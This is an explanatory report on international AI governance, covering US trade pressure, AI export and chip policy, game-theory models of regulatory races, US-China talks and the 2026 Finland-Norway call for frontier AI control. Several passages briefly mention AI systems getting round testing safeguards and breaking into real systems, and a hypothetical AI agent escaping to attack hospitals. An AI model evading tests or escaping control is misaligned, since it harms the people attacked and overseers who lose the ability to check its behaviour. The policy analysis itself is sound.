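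There is a good argument for leaving the institutes without the power to punish developers. A developer that invites testers in before a release has to show them an unfinished model, explain its safeguards and perhaps admit that some of them don't work. If the testers could fine the developer, its lawyers would advise it to hand over as little as possible. An institute that can't punish anyone may therefore find more problems, and find them early enough for the developer to fix them.

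Aviation has used this idea since the 1970s. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if they report it promptly. But pilots have a reason to report because the regulator could otherwise punish them. Most AI institutes are not backed by a regulator with that power, so a developer that refuses to cooperate risks little beyond bad publicity.

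Voluntary access also has practical limits. Independent evaluators say that developers give them access inconsistently and often allow only days for testing. After the summer's incidents, the AI Office had to follow up the companies' voluntary disclosures with formal requests. Formal demands may not produce better information, however, because a company can respond with thousands of useless pages.

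A government could preserve candour by separating the two jobs, as aviation does. Ritchie and colleagues propose a British regulator for the most advanced AI development. That regulator could require testing, which the institute would carry out in confidence. The regulator and the institute would need to agree in advance which findings the institute must pass on. Secrecy would defeat the purpose of testing if, for example, the institute learned that a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus and that the company planned to release the model anyway.

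## How has the US government acted on other countries' AI rules?

Until the end of 2024, the US government mostly asked other countries to join it in safety testing and voluntary commitments. Since 2025 it has opposed international AI regulation, threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules and promoted exports of American AI. Its trade pressure has defeated at least one digital tax. Whether the pressure also made the EU delay parts of the AI Act is much less clear, because European companies wanted a delay too and the technical standards were not ready. These exports come with conditions about cybersecurity and keeping chips away from China, but no requirement to test models for dangerous abilities.

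### From shared testing to "AI opportunity"

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored. The next month the American and British AI safety institutes agreed to test models together, and in November the United States hosted the first meeting of the network of such institutes. None of these steps required other governments to regulate frontier developers.

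In 2022, however, the Biden administration privately urged the EU to narrow the AI Act's definition of AI. It also tried to attach conditions to the sale of American technology. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, while allowing more for data centre operators that met American security standards. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, which had never been enforced.

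Vice President JD Vance announced the new approach at the Paris summit in February 2025, when he warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement. Since the statement was not binding, it was probably objecting to the language about inclusion, sustainability and international governance. A year later the United States signed the Delhi summit's declaration, whose commitments were also voluntary, but its delegation there said the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

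In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models, but the department also told it to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The next month, *America's AI Action Plan* aimed to spread American AI systems, hardware and standards "throughout the world".

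By June 2026 the administration had its own text for other countries to support, the Declaration on AI Opportunity. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented it at a Pax Silica summit. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Helberg argued that governments should not treat AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He also urged them to seek "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to new breakthroughs, rather than try to build every layer of the technology at home.

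### Tariff threats

The main legal tool for punishing a foreign digital rule is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It works like this:

1. The US Trade Representative opens an investigation into another country's law or practice.
2. The office holds talks with that government and asks American companies and the public for evidence.
3. If it finds that the rule is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce, it can propose tariffs or restrictions on that country's services.
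4. It often suspends the penalty while the two governments negotiate.

President Trump has often gone straight to threats. In June 2025 he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, which fell mainly on large American technology companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. This is about as strong as evidence of coercion gets, because Trump made a specific demand and a specific threat, and a government that had defended the tax for years quickly reversed course.

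Europe has faced similar threats. In December 2025 the Trade Representative named European companies, including France's Mistral, that could face restrictions if the EU kept enforcing its digital rules against American firms. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on goods from EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. In a passage posted by Penfrat (2026), Politico reported in October that Washington would not lower its tariffs on European steel and some other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms.

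These threats concern taxes and platform laws. The United States is not known to have imposed a tariff because of another country's AI safety law, but a government drafting such a law would have to consider that it might face similar threats.

The threats have also weakened. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, though other tariff laws remain available. By November EU leaders were open to a fight over a digital tax, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which cites Politico.

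### Clauses in trade agreements

A trade agreement can limit a country's AI rules without mentioning AI safety. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each country from making foreign companies hand over their source code, or "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of selling software there. A regulator can still demand the code for a specific investigation.

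A Canadian law that required every frontier developer to submit its code for inspection before launch would probably break the agreement. Canada could instead let a regulator demand the code after a serious incident. It is less certain whether the ban covers a model's weights, since they are numbers that a computer learned and not code that somebody wrote. A test that only involves sending the model questions and reading its answers should not conflict with the ban.

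The Trump administration's newer texts are vaguer. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", without saying which rules were unjustified. South Korea agreed in November 2025, two months before its AI law took effect, that American companies should not face "unnecessary barriers" from its laws on digital services. Under an agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia would have to consult the United States before concluding a digital trade deal with another country if the deal "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests".

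These three texts give American officials grounds to complain if a government regulates frontier models, though none of them forbids it to. The vaguer the clause, the more a cautious ministry may leave out of its law. That effect would be hard to detect, because there would be no draft of the omitted rules to compare with the law.

The EU statement is more specific about security, committing the EU to work towards "technology security requirements in line with those of the United States" to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The US was therefore asking Europe to follow its security rules in the same document where it complained about European regulation.

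### The export programme

The July 2025 executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025) set up a programme to sell complete AI systems abroad. The order is meant to get other countries to adopt American "standards, and governance models" as well as technology. It requires the State Department to help partners create "pro-innovation" regulation and to look for foreign rules that could make American products less competitive.

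The details came in April 2026, in International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A package goes through these steps:

1. A group of companies, led by an American firm, offers all five layers of an AI system: hardware, data services, models, security and applications.
2. The group shows where its products come from. American content should make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value, and Americans should own at least 51 percent of the company behind the model. The group cannot include a company that is based in a "country of concern", such as China, or controlled from one.
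3. It describes its privacy and security measures and the cybersecurity standards they meet, which can be NIST's or comparable ones suited to the buyer's country.
4. The Commerce Department consults other departments and decides whether the package serves the American national interest.
5. American officials offer the package to foreign buyers. The companies may also get faster reviews of their export licences and help in seeking federal finance.

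As an exception to the ownership rules, a foreign "national champion" can in special cases supply the chips or the model, but only for a package meant for its own country.

In November 2026 the department chose the first 33 groups. The scheme is now called the American SI Exports Program, because the government has called AI "super intelligence" since September. According to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026), there are 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM, and being chosen brings government support but no contract. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that a second route opened on 30 November for companies that want help with a single deal, and that these companies do not have to offer all five layers.

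Before the selection, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If that happens, it will do little to spread American technology and even less to spread American rules.

#### Do the exports carry safety practices?

IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* quotes the Action Plan's requirement that deals meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". In the call for proposals, this means protecting software and data from intruders, so a package could meet every cybersecurity standard and still contain a model that explains how to make a nerve agent. The call's eligibility rules and selection criteria do not cover testing for whether the model would help with biological weapons or act against its user's instructions.

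Some safety work travels anyway, because developers usually sell the same tested model everywhere. That de facto spread would happen without the export programme.

It is less reliable for open-weight models, which the programme also accepts. A local partner can fine-tune such a model for a new language or task, and this can make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The government could require exporters to repeat their safety tests after any fine-tuning. The tests would cost little compared with the hardware, and the requirement would put an American safety practice into contracts around the world without new foreign laws.

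### Chips as leverage

Chip export controls give the United States a stronger tool than tariffs, since Nvidia's chips are much harder to replace than most goods. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), that requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. American-owned buyers are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule also restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

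Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new chip licensing requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. These penalties work much like the aviation ratings, except that a country avoids them by keeping chips from China, which it can do without adopting any rules on dangerous models.

The US government has rewarded cooperation. The same month, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that Qatar could import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Qatar was also one of ten countries behind the San Francisco Declaration, a pledge to fight the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). Singapore signed it too, but became subject to the new licence requirement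 within days.

### The UN and standards bodies

The Action Plan accuses international bodies, including the UN and the OECD, of promoting "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. It tells American diplomats to argue for approaches that favour innovation and to counter Chinese influence.

US opposition has mostly failed at the UN. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A government can refuse to take part in such a body, but no government can veto a General Assembly decision.

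In technical committees, the United States relies more on supplying experts and early drafts than on opposing proposals, which makes sense because it cannot block an ISO standard alone. When the Commerce Department renamed its institute, it said it wanted American "dominance" of international AI standards. So far, the United States has supplied some drafts, but they have not led to a finished standard for frontier models.

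### Did Washington make the EU delay the AI Act?

The Digital Omnibus, which the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Critics of the delay often blame Trump, but the sequence of events fits several explanations:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness criticises the burden of EU digital rules |
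| April 2025 | The US mission to the EU objects to the draft Code of Practice; the standards bodies miss their first deadline |
| July 2025 | More than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, ask for a two-year pause; the Commission refuses and publishes the Code |
| August 2025 | The EU and US issue their trade statement; days later Trump threatens tariffs on countries with digital taxes and platform laws |
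| September 2025 | Draghi calls for a pause in the high-risk rules |
| October 2025 | The standards bodies take exceptional steps to speed up their late work |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the delay |

The best evidence of American influence is that the Commission ruled out a pause in July but proposed one in November, after a summer of trade pressure. An EU official also told the *Financial Times* that Brussels had discussed changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. But Draghi's call and the standards bodies' difficulties fell in the same four months, so we cannot tell from the timing whether American pressure caused the reversal.

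The EU's choice of what to delay is more informative. It kept the original dates for the duties on general-purpose models, and the Commission gained its power to fine developers on schedule. Those duties would have been the obvious ones to postpone if Brussels had been trying to satisfy Washington, because American officials had objected to the Code of Practice and most of the developers it covers are American. Industry lobbying does not explain the choice either, since European companies had also wanted those duties paused.

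Unfinished standards explain why the EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Developers of general-purpose models had the Code of Practice to follow, but companies with high-risk systems were waiting for ten sets of standards. Only one was out by August 2026, when the rules were due to apply. The Commission's first proposal linked the new start date to when the standards would be ready. Worries about competitiveness explain other parts of the package, such as the lighter paperwork for smaller companies.

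The EU would probably have delayed the high-risk rules under any American president. US pressure may have made the decision easier or discouraged opposition to it. The Commission's denials are weak evidence against this, because governments don't like to admit changing a law under threat. Records of what American officials asked for and how the Commission's drafts changed afterwards would be far better evidence.

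The US has kept pressing Europe since then, but not mainly over AI. In August 2026 it urged the EU to ease laws that hold companies responsible for their supply chains, according to CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026).

### The American case and its critics

The administration's main argument is that AI will bring enormous growth and that the United States is in a race with China, so rules that slow American companies help a rival. In *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) adds that the Act's costs fall disproportionately on American firms because they are the leading suppliers of AI to Europe. Nagrath wants the EU to simplify its rules and cooperate more with Washington.

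American companies bear most of the cost of complying with the EU's frontier rules because they build most of the frontier models. Mistral and any Chinese developer selling in Europe have the same duties. The cost looks modest, because the leading developers had safety frameworks before the Code existed. The argument that the rules put American companies at a disadvantage is stronger for openly released Chinese models, since Europeans can download them even if the developer ignores the Commission.

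Critics abroad worry more about dependence. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) points out that free Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek appeal to countries that want more control than a contract with an American provider would give them. USSC, an Australian research centre, notes that American exports come with conditions, including tighter export controls. A country that fears losing access to American chips or models has a reason to buy elsewhere, so the US could weaken its leverage by using it too often.

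### After the 2026 incidents

The summer's incidents did not change the US government's position on international rules. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would watch the technology through its own Justice Department. The same day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the leading AI countries to share information about new safety risks, and Brazil's president called for regulation. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports all three speeches. China does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump even with Xi Jinping.

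The administration moved a little at home when six companies signed its voluntary accord a week after the speech, but Duball describes this as sticking to self-regulation. The White House has not asked other governments to seek the same promises from their developers, although that would have been an easy way to spread an American safety practice.

A bigger change could come once Democrats control Congress. Echikson and Bologa (2026), in *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?*, expect this to give the EU potential partners on technology regulation. Those partners could hold hearings and write bills, but Trump would still run trade negotiations and could veto anything they passed.

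## If one power adopts strict rules first, will its rival follow?

Whether a rival follows probably depends on the rule. A country has little reason to copy a rule that would slow its developers and make it lose a lead, but it may well copy one that mostly protects its own people. The United States and China have not matched each other's binding rules so far, although neither has a national rule on frontier safety that burdens its developers much. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The same week, Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier models. Leaders of about twenty countries and the European Commission signed it, but the US and China did not.

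### Should anyone go first?

The argument against going first is that if the US makes its developers test every new model for three months before using it, Chinese developers get three months to catch up. The world may be no safer, because a dangerous Chinese model could still cause harm everywhere. A lost lead may also be hard to win back, since developers use their best models to help build the next ones.

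*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this problem as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team can gain ground by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger rises with the number of teams and with how much they dislike the idea of a rival winning. It also rises when the teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners.

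People who favour going first reply that rivals can learn from the result. If the strict country's companies stay ahead, the rule appears not to have held them back much. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice in 2025 and are still among the leaders, but they were already doing much of what it required, so their success is weak evidence about the effect of more demanding rules. The first country also produces a legal text and testing methods that others can use.

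A strict law can also make an agreement easier to keep. An American president who promised China limits on training runs would need legal power over American developers, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI law that provides it.

Biological weapons offer some support for both views. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive programme without waiting for the Soviet Union, which helped make the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention possible. The Soviet Union signed the convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its own programme.

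### A worked example

Suppose countries A and B both have frontier developers, and each chooses strict or lax rules. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better. A's result comes first in each pair. In the first version, having the lead matters most:

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A adopts strict rules, B gets a payoff of 3 by matching them and 4 by staying lax, so B stays lax. A then gets 1, when it could have had 2 by staying lax too. A can foresee this, so it doesn't go first. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were strict.

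In the second version, avoiding a disaster matters more than the lead:

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A is lax** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If country B gets a payoff of 4 for matching a strict country A and only 3 for staying lax, it will follow A. But B won't adopt strict rules first if it expects A to stay lax, because its payoff would be 1 instead of 2. Both countries can therefore stay lax, with a payoff of 2 each, while each waits for the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and A can end the wait by adopting strict rules first.

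In practice A may not know which version describes B. Suppose A has the preferences in the second table and thinks there is a probability *p* that B does too. Going first gets A 4 if B follows and 1 if B doesn't, an average of 1 + 3*p*. If A stays lax, so does B, and A gets 2. Going first is therefore worthwhile if *p* is more than one-third, so A doesn't have to be confident that B will follow.

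#### Changing the rival's choice

In the first version, A could threaten a trade penalty. B gets 4 from staying lax and 3 from matching A's rules, so any penalty above 1 would change its choice. A penalty of 1.5, for example, would leave B with only 2.5 if it stayed lax.

The threat works only if B believes it. Trade restrictions also hurt A's own companies and customers, so B may expect A to back down. B could also pretend to match A's rules. If A catches cheating only half the time, a penalty of 1.5 averages out to 0.75, and B is still better off cheating. The penalty would have to be above 2 to deter it.

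A reward of more than 1 for matching would also get B to match. The obvious reward for China is access to better American chips, but those chips would help Chinese developers narrow the US lead. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the US should reject any such "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024.

#### Which version is closer to the truth?

The answer depends partly on how much the rule slows developers down. Two weeks of tests that a developer would mostly run anyway matter little, particularly if its rival is six months behind, but a ban on training larger models could eliminate its lead.

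A country's choice also depends on who would suffer from an accident. If a badly tested model is most likely to harm people in the country that built it, that country has a good reason to be strict whatever its rival does. If the harm would fall mostly abroad, as it might with a model that is good at hacking foreign companies, the country has less reason to restrict the model.

When a danger could come from either country, restraint by one can make restraint by the other more valuable. Suppose a model from either A or B could help someone start a pandemic. While A is lax, strict rules in B don't make B's people much safer, because the pandemic could start with A's model. Once A is strict, B's developers are the main remaining source of danger, so B gains much more from restraining them. B may therefore be willing to follow but unwilling to lead, as in the second table.

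Whether a rival follows also depends on what its government believes it stands to gain or lose. A leader who thinks losing control of AI is a fantasy will consider only the competition. Neither side can rely on the other's rules unless it can check whether developers obey them.

The same two countries can therefore be in both versions at once. The situation between the US and China looks closer to the second table when the goal is to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, since neither gains if the other fails, and closer to the first when the goal is to limit how capable models can become.

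### What Washington and Beijing say about each other

American officials often cite China as a reason not to regulate. The White House titled its 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*. In the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, President Trump argued that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win a race with adversaries. When the *New York Times* asked Vice President Vance in May 2025 whether the US government could pause AI development if it became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, which is the situation shown in the first table.

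Other American politicians have cited China as a reason to regulate AI. When Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, presented his plan for AI laws in June 2023, he warned that the Chinese Communist Party could otherwise set the rules for AI. Congress did not pass such a law.

Chinese officials more often present safety as a condition for progress. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence if the brakes don't work. But China has been more hesitant to regulate than such speeches suggest. It softened its draft rules on generative AI before they took effect in 2023, and dropped a general AI law from its legislative plan in 2025. Fear of falling behind the US may have contributed to both decisions, but so may a weak economy and lobbying by Chinese companies.

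US and Chinese rules so far provide only a weak test of whether one power will follow the other. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government. China did not follow, and Trump later revoked the order. The US has not followed China's binding rules on chatbots either. But Biden's order required reporting without limiting development, and the Chinese rules mostly concern political content that the US government has no wish to censor. Neither country has yet made a significant sacrifice for frontier safety and waited to see what the other would do.

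### The record of talks

The US and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the US export controls lifted. The talks made little progress. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both sides probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither wanted to hand that decision to AI.

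Official talks then stopped until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced plans for a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors" (Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026)). A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement.

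Bessent told CNBC that China was willing to have these discussions "because we are in the lead" (quoted in ClawdBytes, 2026). On this view, the US gets China to negotiate by staying ahead, so going first with strict rules would weaken its position. In the same interview, he praised American companies for cooperating voluntarily and said the government did not want to stifle innovation (quoted in Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

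In September, after the summer's hacking incidents, the US wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed an incident alert system. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they kept chip export controls out of the discussion. This removed the subject that had divided the two sides in Geneva, but also left China without what it most wanted.

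China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). During Xi's state visit to the US later that week, the governments agreed to set up the incident channel and hold another round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

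There has been little visible progress since then. On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep humans in control of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters there had been technical conversations but the government had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). A week later, the November round was still to come, and neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

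An incident channel is useful even if neither country tightens its rules. If an American AI agent escapes and starts attacking Chinese hospitals, a quick warning could help the hospitals defend themselves and stop China from mistaking the attack for a deliberate one. But the US government can warn China only about incidents it knows about, and the state laws on reporting them are narrow. A stronger reporting law at home would make the channel work better, so either country has a reason to pass one without waiting for its rival.

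Former American officials give a different reason for the talks in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They think the talks can inform Washington about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about a rival's progress makes the race more dangerous. Information about accidents, however, can convince both sides that the danger is real. The two governments would therefore do better to share information about accidents than about their progress.

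### Certifying whole countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way to make strict rules pay in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They want a new international organisation to certify countries, much as aviation inspectors check a country's regulator and leave the regulator to check its airlines. It would work roughly like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
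2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and enforces them on its developers.
3. The organisation examines whether each government is doing this, and certifies those that are.
4. Certified countries refuse to import goods that rely on AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them inputs such as advanced chips.
5. The organisation can make these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that keeps trading with outsiders loses its own certificate.

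Under the fifth step, the penalty grows as more countries join. In the first table, suppose that each member's trade is worth 0.25 to B. Four members can impose a penalty of exactly 1, which leaves B indifferent between adopting the rules and refusing. A fifth member raises the penalty to 1.25, so B is better off adopting them. Under the proposal, each government also supervises its own companies, so developers don't have to show their secrets to foreign inspectors.

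Verification is still difficult. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors have a fair chance of finding them. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a regulator made a developer test a model properly, or whether the developer is already using an unreleased model internally. The organisation could therefore certify mock compliance, as happened in banking. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid the rules by moving a project to its defence ministry.

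Open-weight models weaken the trade penalty. Once a developer in an uncertified country publishes a model's weights, a company in a certified country can download the model for free, retrain it and build it into its own software. A customs officer cannot tell from inspecting a car which model wrote the code in its brakes. Members would have to require companies to keep records of the models they use, and a dishonest company could leave one out. A trade ban also would not stop a criminal from using the model.

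The hardest problem is getting the developers' home states to join. If the US stayed outside, members would have to refuse American goods that rely on American AI, which would soon be a large share of American exports. They also could not threaten to withhold the best AI chips, because American companies design most of them. If the US joined and China did not, members could put real pressure on China by threatening to withhold chips and access to rich markets. The system therefore needs the support of at least one of the two countries it most needs to restrain. Trump has rejected global control of AI, so American support will have to wait for a change of policy.

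### The September 2026 call

Finland and Norway tried to start with willing countries. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway had been phoning other leaders after researchers at AI companies publicly warned about the speed of development. He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). He and President Alexander Stubb of Finland published their appeal on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly.

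President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories write that AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real systems. AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", in their view, and countries should not fall further behind in access to its benefits. They ask for action from three groups:

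- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release. Independent evaluators should get enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses agreed levels of capability.

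At launch the Finnish president's page listed leaders or ministers of twenty countries, and the president of the European Commission:

| Region | Signatories on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain, and the European Commission |
| Rest of Europe | Iceland, Moldova, Norway, Türkiye |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
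| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| North America | Canada |

Twenty-one countries had signed the call when the Dutch government published it a day later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not, though the call remained open to other leaders. Three of the signatories, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, had helped found China's AI organisation two months earlier, so the group was not an anti-Chinese bloc.

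The call creates no legal duties. It has no deadline, capability threshold or budget, and it does not specify who would impose the "mandatory" testing. Governments could impose it themselves, but most of the signatories have not. Of the countries in Schwab and colleagues' sample, Canada, Kenya and Singapore do not legally require developers to evaluate their models. Støre and Stubb may have kept the text vague so that more leaders could sign it quickly.

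Several other meetings took up the same ideas in November. In Paris, governments and AI companies promised to check the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to warn each other of serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). The UK had not signed the call, but it issued a joint statement with Norway that covered AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

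On 23 November Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the call (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so somebody else will have to pursue the deadline. Norway plans to make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026).

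#### What can the signatories do without the US and China?

Middle powers can start with their own laws. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can fill gaps in domestic rules before the world agrees on which capabilities to prohibit. They also think middle powers are badly placed to write treaties that bind frontier developers, but well placed to build the systems such treaties would need. These countries could agree on a single form for reporting incidents, share the reports they receive, and accept each other's test results. They can do this without American or Chinese permission, and they would give up fairly little because they have no frontier lead to lose. For the same reason, their example won't persuade Washington that it can adopt strict rules without giving up too much.

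Other countries' best opportunity may be to treat both powers alike. In the first table, suppose they impose a penalty of 1.5 on each power that is lax. If A is strict, B gets 3 by matching and 2.5 by staying lax. If A is lax, B gets 1 by being strict and 0.5 by staying lax. Each power now does better with strict rules whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other or go first.

It is hard to find a penalty that the signatories would really impose. The Commission can keep a dangerous model off the EU market, but banning every American and Chinese frontier model would leave Europeans without the best AI. The Netherlands has leverage through ASML, the only company that sells the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Withholding those machines would eventually slow both powers, but it would not affect data centres that already exist, and the US would certainly retaliate.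 The signatories' governments could make a narrower, more credible threat to buy no model until an evaluator they trust has tested it. Developers that refused testing would lose some contracts, and the governments could still buy from a competitor that agreed.
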